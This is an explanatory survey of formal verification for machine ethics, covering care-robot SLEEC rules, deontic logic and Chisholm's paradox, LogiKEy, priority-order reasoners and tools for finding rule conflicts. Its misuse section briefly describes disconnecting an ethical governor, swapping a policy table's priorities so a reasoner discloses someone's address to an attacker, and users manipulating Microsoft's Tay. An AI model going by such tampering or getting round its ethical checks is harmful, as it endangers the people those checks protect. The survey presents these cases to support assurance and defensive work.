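# Formal verification of ethical rules for machines, and preventing their misuse

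## Ethical rules in machines and what it means to verify them

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research concerned with making machines behave ethically. Some of the machines it has produced have explicit ethical rules, which state in a formal language what the machine must, may and must not do. Formal verification uses mathematics or logic to show that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a precisely stated requirement. Roboticists already used it to check that robots move safely, and in the mid-2010s a few groups began to apply it to ethical rules. Explicit rules also create a security problem, because a person who gains access to them can delete or rewrite them, or use the system built around them for another purpose.

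### A care robot and its rules

The European project ALMI built a prototype home-care robot, a mobile machine with an arm, for a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps the user cook pasta and calls emergency support after a fall or a fire. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot as its running example. One of the robot's rules is roughly that when it detects a person on the floor, it calls emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes.

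The "unless" clause is a defeater, which cancels or replaces what the rule otherwise requires. Here it protects the user's autonomy. The full rule, including this clause, is a SLEEC rule (social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural). Together, the robot's rules form its specification, which states precisely what the robot must and must not do.

The rule can conflict with another that requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the user falls, refuses help, and the alarm goes off a minute later, the second rule requires a call that the first forbids. The first rule also fails if the user is unconscious. She cannot assent, so the defeater applies, and the robot must not call for help even though she needs it most.

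Calinescu and colleagues also describe a fault in a candidate design rather than in the rules. The design let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. A checking tool found a trace, which is a record of the events in one run of the system, in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the errand and two more to obtain assent and call, which is one minute over the limit. A run that breaks a requirement, as this one does, is called a counterexample.

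A machine's ethical rules raise three separate questions. Are the rules consistent with one another? Does the system follow them? Are they the right rules? Verification proper checks whether a system meets its stated requirement, while validation checks whether that requirement is the one people wanted.

The repair to the fall rule shows why it is useful to keep these apart. Calinescu and colleagues limited the ban on calling to responsive users and shortened it from four minutes to one. This removes the clash with the smoke rule, because a one-minute ban always ends before the two minutes run out. But a conscious user's refusal now stops the robot from calling for one minute instead of four, and no consistency checker can determine whether that trade-off is acceptable. Formal analysis found even the case of the unconscious user only because it included the robot's safety purpose, which a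 tool could compare with the rules.

### Which machines have rules to check

Most machines contain nothing to check in this way. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a 2009 essay by the philosopher James Moor in the magazine Philosophy Now, sorts machines into four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent merely has good or bad effects, as a digital watch does if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or security built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the account and pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent uses general principles to work out what to do in varied situations, including those where the principles conflict. A full ethical agent makes such judgments too, and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. Moor left open whether a machine could ever be a full ethical agent, and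 recommended explicit agents as the target for research.

Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* illustrates the two lower kinds with knives. A surgeon or a murderer can use an ordinary knife, while airlines hand out blunt plastic ones because they are harder to misuse.

The verification of ethical rules concerns explicitly ethical systems, which represent right and wrong and reason about them when choosing an action. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, describes an explicit agent as a machine whose normative premises appear directly in its program or its reasoning. These premises give an inspector something to examine, whereas an object such as a plastic knife contains no statement of its ethics.

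Explicit systems are not necessarily safer. In 2018, Dennis and Slavkovik argued in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* that implicit agents are clearly better where they suffice, because designers can evaluate the agents' moral choices while building them. Explicit reasoning becomes the only option when the surroundings are too complex or unpredictable for designers to do this.

In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) define the distinction differently from Moor. They call an agent explicitly ethical only if nobody can guarantee that it will always choose an ethical action. A machine proven to behave well is therefore implicit, however much moral vocabulary its program contains. Verifying an explicit agent could guarantee only that it always takes certain considerations into account. Slavkovik co-authored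 both 2018 papers, which classify some of the same systems differently, so the disagreement seems to be more about terminology than about what anyone can prove. Work on verification has mostly used the broader sense of "explicit".

### Written rules and learned behaviour

Designers can write ethical principles into a machine in advance (the top-down approach), or they can train it on examples and let it generalise (the bottom-up approach). *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) gives the bottom-up example of Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million human judgments to predict moral verdicts on everyday situations.

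Learning copes better with unforeseen situations but, according to *Principles2Plan* (2025), is less interpretable. Similarly, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of some thirty researchers and practitioners, notes that symbolic systems are often easier to verify, while learned ones typically scale better. Learning doesn't remove the need to choose a moral theory, because, as *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) points out, somebody still decides which features of a situation the system takes into account. If those features are consequences and not motives, the designers have already favoured theories that judge actions by their consequences.

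Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, get their values mainly through training. Drechsler and Plump (2026) observe in *Formal Raising* that training can strongly discourage a behaviour and still leave some probability that it will occur. A formal invariant, a condition that must hold throughout, excludes a state altogether, though only within the modelled system. This difference affects what a check can establish. Written principles alone do not turn a tendency into an invariant. Constitutional AI, a training method that starts from a written list of principles, uses them mostly to generate critiques and learning signals, so it still produces a tendency.

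Some systems combine learning with explicit rules. GenEth, one of the systems in Dennis and Slavkovik's survey, used the judgments of professional ethicists to learn a readable principle for preferring one action to another. People can inspect a principle in that form whether it was learned or written by hand.

### The ethical governor

If parts of a machine are hard to check, designers can still put its ethical rules in a part that is easier to check. The best-known design of this type is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues proposed for armed military robots. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. This separate component sits between the robot's controller and its motors and weapons, examines proposed actions, and blocks or replaces those that break the rules.

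The governor intercepts any proposal to use lethal force and turns the available sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as that the target is near a cultural landmark. It compares these with a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and vetoes the attack if it would violate any of them. It then checks whether a rule requires the attack and vetoes it if none does. Finally, it searches for the weapon and release position that would do the least collateral damage, and vetoes the attack if no option is acceptable. In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The controller proposed to fire, but the governor blocked the shot because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

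The governor used prohibitions and obligations, which are concepts from deontic logic, but its reasoning was not based on a formal logical theory. Dennis and Slavkovik argue that the reasoning alone therefore cannot guarantee correct conclusions. They also stress that the design depends heavily on good information. Arkin's group called accurate target recognition a "major assumption", and much other work in machine ethics makes a similar assumption without acknowledging it. A later project rebuilt the governor for healthcare.

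### Model checking on four states

A separate ethical component is small enough to examine exhaustively, usually by model checking. In model checking, a program checks every possible run of a system, or of a finite model of it, against a logical requirement. The late call in the care-robot example can be modelled with four states.

- Cooking: the user is on her feet and the robot is fetching ingredients.
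- Unattended: the user is on the floor and the robot is still on its errand.
- Attended: the user is on the floor and the robot is beside her.
- Called: the robot has called emergency support.

Each step takes one minute. The system can stay in Cooking or move to Unattended. From Unattended, it can stay there because the errand drags on, or move to Attended. Attended leads to Called, the final state. The user always agrees, which keeps the model small.

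The requirement is that whenever the user is on the floor, the robot reaches the state Called within four minutes. This must hold at every moment of every run. In temporal logic, the logic of statements about time, the requirement is G(floor → F≤4 called), where G means "always" and F≤4 means "at some point in the next four steps".

The cooking can last any length of time, so there are infinitely many runs. The checker can still cover them all by tracking only the current state and the minutes since the fall, up to five, which gives at most 24 combinations. It finds this run: Cooking, Unattended, Unattended, Unattended, Unattended, Attended, Called. The call comes five minutes after the fall, so the requirement fails. Without the step from Unattended to itself, the robot drops its errand at once. Every fall then leads to a call in two minutes, and the checker confirms that the requirement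 holds.

That is a real proof, but it covers only those four states, and none of them represents a camera that misses the fall. A proof relies on a simplified description of the environment, called the world model, and does not cover anything that model omits.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, accept this limit and build their method around it. They apply model checking to the program that makes a machine's high-level decisions, examining all its possible executions, and verify its choices instead of the outcomes in the world. They aim to show that the program never selects an option that its own information marks as unsafe. If harm still follows, the fault lies in the information. Researchers have similarly used model checking on a real domestic robot, the Care-O-bot, to check properties of its decision-making. This robot butler, in a sensor-fitted house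 at the University of Hertfordshire, is one of the case studies in Farrell and colleagues.

### Assurance and misuse as one problem

The position paper by Charisi and colleagues covers both verification and deliberate misuse. Nine philosophers and engineers wrote it after a week-long seminar in 2016. They start by observing that a machine has no motive of its own to behave ethically. The motive comes from designers, users and regulators, and each group needs convincing in a different way. A proof in temporal logic, for example, might satisfy an engineer but mean nothing to a user. Designers need techniques that show where faults remain. Users need to know that the machine is safe and respects the norms they live by, and they need protection from marketing that encourages too much trust. Regulators need to establish that the machine complies with standards, and insurers need to know who is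 liable.

The paper presents formal proof as feasible for only parts of a system. Learned components contain no symbolic statement of what they have learned, which this kind of proof requires, and complete systems are too complex. Testing can cover many more situations, including physical ones, but it is not exhaustive. The paper therefore proposes proving what can be proved about the core, stating clearly how far the checking went, and leaving the regulator, manufacturer or user to judge whether that is enough. Nine years later, Farrell and colleagues still call the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved.

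Charisi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of misuse: breaking into a machine's code, building a machine to be unethical from the start, and manipulating one through ordinary interaction. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversation, so users could get it to make offensive statements without hacking it. They did so almost at once, and the company withdrew it 16 hours after its launch in March 2016. Charisi and colleagues also imagine children who discover that driverless cars slow down for them and make a game of it, until irritated passengers get the safeguards disabled.

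One of their proposals shows how closely verifying ethical rules and preventing misuse are connected. They suggest storing a robot's ethics in a standard, readable script that regulators can inspect, but add that the script will need protection from hackers. Making the file easy for inspectors to find and read also makes it easier for intruders to find.

Misuse of explicit rules takes three forms, one of which is removing them. A governor that sits between the controller and the motors is easy to verify because it is separate, but that separation may also make it easy to disconnect. Once it is disconnected, the controller's proposed actions go straight to the motors.

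A machine's ethical rules can be altered. Drechsler and Plump describe a reasoner that reads its ethical policy, a set of principles with an order that ranks violations, from a table. Protection of life has priority 100 and truthfulness 50, so when an attacker asks where someone is, the program lies. An institution can change the priorities without changing the reasoner, which the designers consider an advantage. But if someone swaps those two numbers, the same program gives the attacker the address, and any proof that it picks the best option under its table still holds. Removing or altering the rules without authority is tampering.

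Someone can also repurpose the mechanism that makes a robot behave ethically. A robot that protects people has to predict what would harm them, and that prediction is just as useful to someone who wants to harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield showed this with robots in a shell game.

### Kinds of evidence

Consistency checks examine the rules by themselves, before there is any machine to run them. Proofs cover the rules together with the reasoner and show what it will choose, given the information it receives. Tests include the physical robot or the working AI agent, but they cover only the situations that someone tried. A closely related method, runtime enforcement, monitors a system while it runs and changes its actions so that it keeps to its rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses as its reference scenario a humanoid robot that coaches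 diabetes patients through their exercises.

Human review is the only one of these that directly addresses whether the rules are right, and it is easy to skip once a certificate exists. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey on agents built from language models, calls this danger "the completeness illusion": people expect a verified system to be safe even when its specification leaves out something that matters. The survey also treats writing a specification as a form of power, since whoever writes it decides which behaviours the system permits and which it blocks. The evidence on tampering and repurposing comes mostly from demonstrated attacks, security engineering and law.

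## Writing ethical principles as formal rules

Before a program can check an ethical principle, somebody has to write it in a formal language, and every such language leaves something out. Deontic logic, which philosophers developed to study duty in general, treats obligation as a logical operator. SLEEC rules tie each duty to an event that a particular robot can detect. Priority orders rank principles by how serious it is to break them.

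### Obligation as a logical operator

Deontic logic adds an operator O to ordinary logic, so that Op means "it is obligatory that p". Prohibition and permission are defined using O. Prohibition, Fp, is O¬p, meaning it is obligatory that p not happen (¬ means "not"). Permission, Pp, is ¬O¬p, meaning there is no obligation to avoid p.

The simplest system, standard deontic logic, has two characteristic axioms:

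- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory too.
- D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

Logicians usually explain these formulas with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. Op is true when p holds in every ideal world, and axiom D means that there is at least one ideal world. Under this axiom, two incompatible duties form a contradiction, so the logic cannot consistently represent a real dilemma, in which both duties hold.

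In 2005 Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed mechanising deontic logic to make robots ethical. A year later, in *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) made it a general requirement that a robot perform an action only if the action can be proved permissible in a deontic logic that people have selected. Without such a proof, the robot must not perform the action, even if no rule forbids it.

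That makes the choice of logic important, and standard deontic logic goes wrong as soon as somebody has broken a rule.

### Chisholm's paradox

Machines break rules, sometimes by accident and sometimes for want of a better option, so a specification needs to cover what a machine should do after a breach. Logicians call duties of this kind contrary-to-duty obligations. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed how hard they are to state, with a story about a man named Jones:

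1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that Jones tells them to expect him if he goes.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them to expect him.
4. In fact, Jones does not go.

The four sentences are plainly consistent, and none follows from the others. A good translation should preserve both features. If g stands for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", sentence 1 is Og and sentence 4 is ¬g. In each of the two conditionals, O can cover the whole conditional, as in O(g → t), or only its second half, as in g → Ot, so there are four possible translations. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, tested all four in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs and can also search for them.

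| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | The four sentences contradict one another |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from 1, and sentence 2 from 4 |

The first translation is closest to the English, but it leads to a contradiction. Sentences 1 and 2 imply Ot by axiom K, while sentences 3 and 4 imply O¬t. Axiom D rules out having both.

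In the second translation, Jones goes in every ideal world, so a conditional that begins "if he does not go" is trivially true in all of them. Sentence 3 therefore follows automatically, but so does its opposite, O(¬g → t), which says that if Jones stays at home, he ought to tell them he is coming. The third translation has a similar defect. Jones does not in fact go, so "if he goes, he ought to tell them" is true whatever comes after the comma.

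This problem arises because standard deontic logic only divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones. Once Jones has decided to stay at home, every world still open to him is non-ideal. He needs to know which of these is least bad, but the logic does not rank them.

### Conditional obligation

Later logics add the ranking and replace O with a two-place operator, O(t | g), which means "t is obligatory, given g". In Lennart Åqvist's system E, a betterness relation compares the possible worlds, and O(t | g) is true when t holds in all the best worlds where g holds.

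Jones's story then needs four worlds. Ranked from best to worst, they are the worlds where he goes and tells his neighbours, stays at home and says nothing, goes unannounced, and stays at home after promising to come. He goes in the best world, so going is obligatory. He tells them in the best world where he goes, and keeps quiet in the best world where he stays, so all three obligations are true together. Sentence 4 only specifies which kind of world is the real one. None of the obligations is redundant, because each can be made false by swapping two worlds in the ranking while the other two obligations stay true.

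Jones tells his neighbours in the best world overall, so his unconditional duty to tell them still holds after he has decided not to go. A robot that checked only its unconditional duties would get the wrong answer, so it has to check what is obligatory given the current facts. José Carmo and Andrew Jones addressed this with a logic that has separate operators for ideal and actual obligations. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) lists other solutions from the past fifty years, such as attaching each duty to a point in time, and adds one in which norms are constraints that a program can set aside.

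### LogiKEy

With so many candidate logics, building a theorem prover for each would be slow. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, avoid the problem with a framework named LogiKEy. They translate each deontic logic into higher-order logic, a very expressive classical logic for which good provers already exist. Every formula becomes a function that returns true or false at each world. The obligation O(ψ | φ) of system E, for example, becomes

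∀w [(φ(w) ∧ ∀y (φ(y) → w ≥ y)) → ψ(w)]

In words, among the worlds where φ holds, ψ must also hold in every one that is at least as good as all the others. The whole translation of system E takes about thirty lines of code. A pen-and-paper proof shows that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic, so provers built for higher-order logic give correct answers about system E.

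LogiKEy has three layers. Users choose a logic in the first, write an ethical or legal theory in that logic in the second, and apply the theory to a concrete case in the third. If the results look wrong, they can go back and change the logic itself.

Benzmüller and colleagues tried this on European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully, and if it has processed some data unlawfully, it must erase them. A separate agreement obliges it to keep data that it has processed lawfully. In the example, the company has processed data about a man called Peter unlawfully. The example has the same form as Chisholm's story, in the first of the four translations. Under standard deontic logic, the provers derived both a duty to erase Peter's data and a duty to keep them. Because anything follows from a contradiction, they also derived a duty to kill Mary, the other person in the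 example. Under system E, the tools found a model in which all the statements are true, and another in which there is no duty to kill Mary.

A logic this expressive can also express a philosopher's whole argument. Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must, to be consistent, accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalised the argument step by step, and the provers helped them find and fix some minor faults. The proof shows that Gewirth's conclusion follows from his premises and the axioms that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wrote for him, so a reader who rejects one of those premises or axioms can still reject the conclusion. The formalisation had to generalise over properties as well as individuals, for example to say that freedom and well-being are necessary for any purpose. Work on the principle of double effect, which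 concerns harm that is a side effect of a good aim, has also needed quantifiers.

The expressiveness of higher-order logic makes it undecidable, so no procedure is guaranteed to settle every question in it. Logics that involve time are particularly difficult to work with. When a student embedded a logic of action through time, the model finder returned nothing useful, because that logic requires infinite models and the tool searches only for finite ones.

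### From principle to proxy to rule

SLEEC rules give up most of this generality. Their designers start with one machine and the people it will serve, as Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, did with a robot that helps people to get dressed. Their process has five stages:

1. Identify the high-level principles that apply, such as dignity or privacy.
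2. Connect each principle to something the robot can do or detect, and write preliminary rules.
3. Look for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns that the rules raise.
4. Find conflicts and resolve them where possible.
5. Assess the impact of each rule and extend it with exceptions.

Townsend and colleagues derive specific instructions for a care robot from the principle of dignity. For example, the robot should address a user as "Doctor" or "Rabbi" if she prefers, let her make her own tea if she wants to, leave doors open so she can move around, and help with religious garments. None of these instructions follows from the word "dignity" by logic alone. Townsend and colleagues insist that applying a principle is never mechanical and that the attempt may lead people to revise the principle. They also concede that talking to stakeholders can expose deeper disagreement than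 anyone expected.

The second stage usually relies on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a value. No sensor detects autonomy, but a care robot can recognise whether its user says yes, so the designers of the ALMI robot used assent as a proxy for autonomy and connected it to speech recognition. The proxy makes the rule executable but is also its weak point, as the earlier example of an unconscious user who cannot assent shows.

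The finished rules follow a fixed pattern. ALMI's mealtime rule reads:

`when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater`

Words that start with a capital letter are events, which happen at an instant, and words that start with a small letter are measures, which the robot can look up when it needs them. A rule starts with a trigger event and an optional condition, followed by a response with an optional time limit, and then any number of defeaters. A defeater may have its own response and time limit. If it has no response, the rule lapses when the defeater applies. `RemindLater` has no time limit here, so the rule does not specify how much later the reminder must come.

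A response can also be a prohibition, as in the defeater of the rule about falls: `unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`.

Philosophers distinguish two ways to defeat a reason. Suppose a robot has a reason to help because it sees what looks like a person lying on the floor. If the person refuses help, the robot has a contrary reason. If the shape turns out to be a coat, the original reason disappears. SLEEC rules use "unless" for both cases, so readers have to work out from a rule's content which one is meant.

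### What "unless" means

The word "unless" has caused a dispute. The usual example is a rule for a nursing-home robot. When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it should open them, unless she is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and tells her why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

In the first part of the rule, the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed. "Unless" can mean an inclusive "or", where at least one of the two things must be true, or an exclusive "or", where exactly one must be. If the user has asked, there are four cases.

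| User undressed? | Curtains opened? | Inclusive reading | Exclusive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| No | No | Broken | Broken |
| Yes | No | Kept | Kept |
| Yes | Yes | Kept | Broken |

The readings differ only in the last case, presumably the one that mattered most to whoever wrote the rule. On the inclusive reading, a robot that exposes an undressed user to the street complies with the rule.

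*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless defends the inclusive reading, following the logician W. V. O. Quine. A listener who hears "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" will probably infer that if Ana is in Rome, she will be absent. But the speaker can add "though if she is in Rome she may still join remotely" without contradiction. An inference that a speaker can cancel in this way is only a suggestion, not part of the sentence's meaning.

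The argument is convincing about English, and it gives rule-writers a practical reason never to leave "unless" on its own. The phrase "in which case" restores the missing half. Troquard and colleagues define "φ unless ψ in which case χ" as (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ). The full curtain rule then becomes three plain conditionals, all of which assume that the user has asked:

- If she is dressed, the robot must open the curtains.
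- If she is undressed and not highly distressed, it must not open them, and it must say why.
- If she is undressed and highly distressed, it must open them.

Ordinary solvers can process rules in this form. Working out whether a duty follows from a set of rules is coNP-complete, so the time required in the worst case probably grows exponentially with the size of the set. The translation uses separate variables for the duty to open the curtains and the duty not to. Classical logic allows both to be true at once, so engineers have to add a statement that they exclude each other. In deontic logic, axiom D already rules out this conflict.

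In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) object to treating "unless" as a connective at all. They point out that "p unless q unless r" could be translated as either p ∨ q ∨ r or (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r), which are not equivalent. If only q is true, the first is true and the second is false, because neither p nor r holds. Assadi and Inverardi prefer a chain of "if", "else if" and "else".

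This changes little for the curtain rule. Both versions open and close the curtains in exactly the same cases, though the rewritten one drops the duty to tell the user why the curtains are staying closed. Inverardi is an author of both papers. The general template turns "when c₀ then a₀ unless c₁ in which case a₁" into "if c₀ then a₀, else if c₁ then a₁". If c₀ is the user's request, a robot following the template would never reach the exception after a request. The curtain example avoids this problem because it replaces the request with "the user is dressed".

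A less noticed but seemingly more serious difference is that the same English sentence can produce different behaviour depending on which group's tools process it. Suppose the last clause required the robot to call a nurse instead of opening the curtains, and a user who is dressed but highly distressed asks for them to be opened. Troquard and colleagues place the second exception inside the first, so it applies only to undressed users, and the robot opens the curtains. In the rule language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, the outermost defeater whose condition is true determines the action, whether or not the earlier conditions are true, so the robot calls the nurse. Troquard and colleagues mention the other bracketing as an alternative in a footnote.

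Assadi and Inverardi's second complaint is that "dressed" and "highly distressed" are matters of degree. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In their example, the user gives each type of clothing a score: 0.4 for a top, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt, and 0.8 for nightwear. She counts as dressed at 0.8 or above. A T-shirt and trousers make 0.9, and a second T-shirt adds nothing. For distress, the robot combines age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature into a score between 0 and 1, and it opens the curtains for an undressed user if the score is above 0.6. In the worked case the score is 0.635, so the curtains open. They would have stayed closed with a threshold of 0.65, so the outcome still depends on the number someone chooses.

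### Priority orders

People who write SLEEC rules have to foresee each exception and write it down, whereas Drechsler and Plump's approach uses no written exceptions. Their policy table gives each property a priority and marks whether it is strict. For every action a planner proposes, the program records which properties the action would violate.

To compare actions a and b, let V(a, k) be the number of properties at priority k that a violates. The program starts at the highest priority and works down until it reaches a level k where V(a, k) and V(b, k) differ. It ranks the action with fewer violations at that level as better and ignores all lower levels.

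In the case of the attacker who asks where someone is, the comparison looks like this:

| Priority | Property | Tell the truth | Give false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Protection of life | Violated | Satisfied |
| 50 | Truthfulness | Satisfied | Violated |

At level 100 the count is one against zero, so the program chooses the lie and never reaches level 50. The exception for lying to save a life results from two independent properties and their order, not from a rule written for that case, and the program still records the lie as a violation of truthfulness. Other conflicts work the same way. Avoiding serious harm has priority 90 and privacy 40, so the program discloses a confidential fact when that would prevent serious harm. Dennis and colleagues had earlier ranked the plans of an unmanned aircraft in a similar way.

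The numbers only set an order. Priority 100 is not twice as important as priority 50, and no number of lower-priority violations can outweigh a single higher-priority one. The result also depends on which actions the planner proposes. If it had proposed refusing to answer, and had predicted that this would keep the person safe, refusing would have ranked above both telling the truth and lying.

Before comparing actions in any other way, the program rejects any action that violates a strict property if some alternative violates none. In the published table, non-discrimination is strict and protection of life is not. Taken literally, these yes-or-no entries would make the program choose an action that endangers a life over one that saves it by discriminating. Drechsler and Plump present the table as an illustration, not as the correct ethics.

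If the counts are equal at every level, the program reports that the policy does not determine an answer, and a person can decide or add a property. Drechsler and Plump prefer this to an arbitrary tie-break, which would give a false impression of certainty. They describe a tie as a case where both actions violate the same properties, but the formula compares only counts, so two actions that violate different properties of equal priority can also tie. For example, if an institution gave truthfulness and privacy the same priority, the program could not choose between telling a lie and disclosing private information.

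Ties also arise between actions that most people would not consider equal. Each property is either violated or not, so an action that endangers one person and an action that endangers five both score one violation of "protection of life". Unless the actions differ on another property, the program reports that it cannot decide. Drechsler and Plump mention quantitative risk as a possible refinement.

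### Exceptions, time, conflict and readability

| | Deontic logic | SLEEC rules | Priority orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | Separate conditional obligations | Defeaters inside each rule | Result from the ranking |
| Time | Needs additional operators | Time limits are part of the syntax | Proposed as an extra layer |
| Conflict | A contradiction in the standard system; some later systems tolerate it | Authors must find and repair it in advance | The ranking settles it, or the program reports a tie |
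| Readability | Requires training | Close to English | A short table, with definitions in code |

The example of the care robot's fallen user shows how the approaches handle exceptions differently. If she is conscious and refuses help, the original SLEEC rule forbids the robot from calling for help during the next four minutes. Drechsler and Plump give protection of life a priority of 100 and autonomy a priority of 70, so a robot that predicted danger to her life would call at once. Their ranking also works when the user is unconscious, a case in which the SLEEC rule fails. But it overrides every refusal that the robot considers life-threatening, and a designer who wanted to respect some of these refusals would have to add properties or change the order.

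System E can express both a robot's duty to call for help when a user has fallen and its duty not to call when a user has fallen and refuses help. Together, these duties imply that a fallen user ought not to refuse help. If the robot calls in all the best worlds where the user has fallen, and does not call in the best worlds where she has fallen and refuses, then she does not refuse in any of the best worlds where she has fallen. Her refusal therefore counts as a breach, like Jones's failure to go, although the designers meant it as a right. They can avoid this by limiting the first duty to users who assent, but that amounts to writing the defeater by hand.

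Only the SLEEC notation has built-in deadlines, though classical translations like that of Troquard and colleagues lose them. Drechsler and Plump's published program compares single actions. To handle sequences of actions, they propose borrowing temporal operators from a language that hardware engineers use. A property could then require authorisation before any dangerous action, or help within two steps of a threat. The same comparison would rank whole sequences, placing one that reveals a patient's details and brings help in time above one that keeps the details private and brings no help.

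SLEEC rules have a clear advantage for readers without training in logic, because their designers developed the notation with non-technical stakeholders and tested it on them. But a lawyer who reads "unless" in its everyday sense may approve a rule that means something else. A priority table is shorter still, but a row labelled "autonomy" doesn't show what the program counts as a violation. Deontic logic is the hardest to read. In a university course built on LogiKEy, Benzmüller and colleagues found that Isabelle's syntax was a recurring obstacle, especially for students who could not program. They use a tool that draws countermodels as diagrams, and they let language models produce first drafts of a formalisation, which the prover then tests. The students still have to judge whether the definitions capture what the original sentence meant.

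## Checking a set of rules for conflicts and gaps

Once the rules are in a formal language, a program can search them for faults before anyone builds the robot. The program needs only the rules and, for some faults, a list of what the robot must be able to do or must never do.

### Five faults

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define five faults that a set of SLEEC rules can have. A robot that helps people to dress can illustrate all of them:

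- Conflict: whenever something triggers a certain rule, the robot has to break that rule or another. For example, one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes when a dressed user asks, and another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after any request.
- Situational conflict: the rules are usually compatible, but some sequence of events leaves the robot no way to keep them all. Suppose that a call for support obliges the robot to open the curtains within 40 minutes, and a request from the user obliges it to keep them closed for 30. If the request comes more than ten minutes after the call and the curtains are still closed, the robot cannot obey both rules.
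- Redundancy: the other rules already imply this one. If a request makes the robot announce that it will open the curtains, and the announcement makes it open them within 20 minutes, a separate rule to open them within 30 adds nothing.
- Insufficiency: the robot can keep every rule and still cause a harm that its designers wanted to prevent. A rule to open the curtains for a dressed user does not stop the robot from opening them for an undressed one.
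- Over-restrictiveness: the rules forbid something the robot is meant to do. If it must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call, it cannot stay with her for half an hour.

### Faults as questions about traces

A set of formulas is satisfiable if something makes all of them true at once. For SLEEC rules, this is a trace with the times of the events and the values of the measures. To look for a fault, the tool adds a statement to the rules and checks whether any trace satisfies both the rules and the statement.

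| Fault | What the tool checks | It reports a fault if |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | All the rules, plus "this rule's trigger occurs" | No trace exists |
| Redundancy | The other rules, plus "the robot breaks this rule" | No trace exists |
| Over-restrictiveness | All the rules, plus "the robot achieves this purpose" | No trace exists |
| Insufficiency | All the rules, plus "this harm occurs" | A trace exists |

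In the curtain conflict, suppose a dressed user makes a request at minute t. The first rule requires the robot to open the curtains at some minute s, where t ≤ s ≤ t + 30. The second forbids it from opening them at any minute from t to t + 40. No value of s satisfies both rules, so no trace contains such a request, and the tool reports a conflict.

Situational conflicts don't fit this scheme, because the tool has to find a history and then show that it has no acceptable continuation. Feng and colleagues simplify the search by using the fact that every time limit in a SLEEC rule is a single unbroken interval. A duty is blocked if prohibitions cover all the time left for carrying it out, so the tool looks for a history that triggers a rule whose response is already blocked.

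Every situational conflict that the tool finds this way is real, but the tool misses some. It does not check for what Feng and colleagues call transitive conflicts, in which no response is blocked at the moment the rule applies. These presumably include cases where the robot can do its duty, but doing it triggers a second duty that it cannot fulfil. A negative result therefore does not prove that situational conflicts are absent, as it does for each of the other four faults.

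### Checking pairs and checking the whole set

Two families of tools check SLEEC rules. In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) translate each rule into tock-CSP, a process algebra, which is a notation for describing processes that run side by side and interact through shared events. An event called tock marks the passing of each unit of time. The model checker FDR then checks the rules in pairs for conflicts and redundancy. A conflict can appear as a deadlock, where the two processes have no possible next step together.

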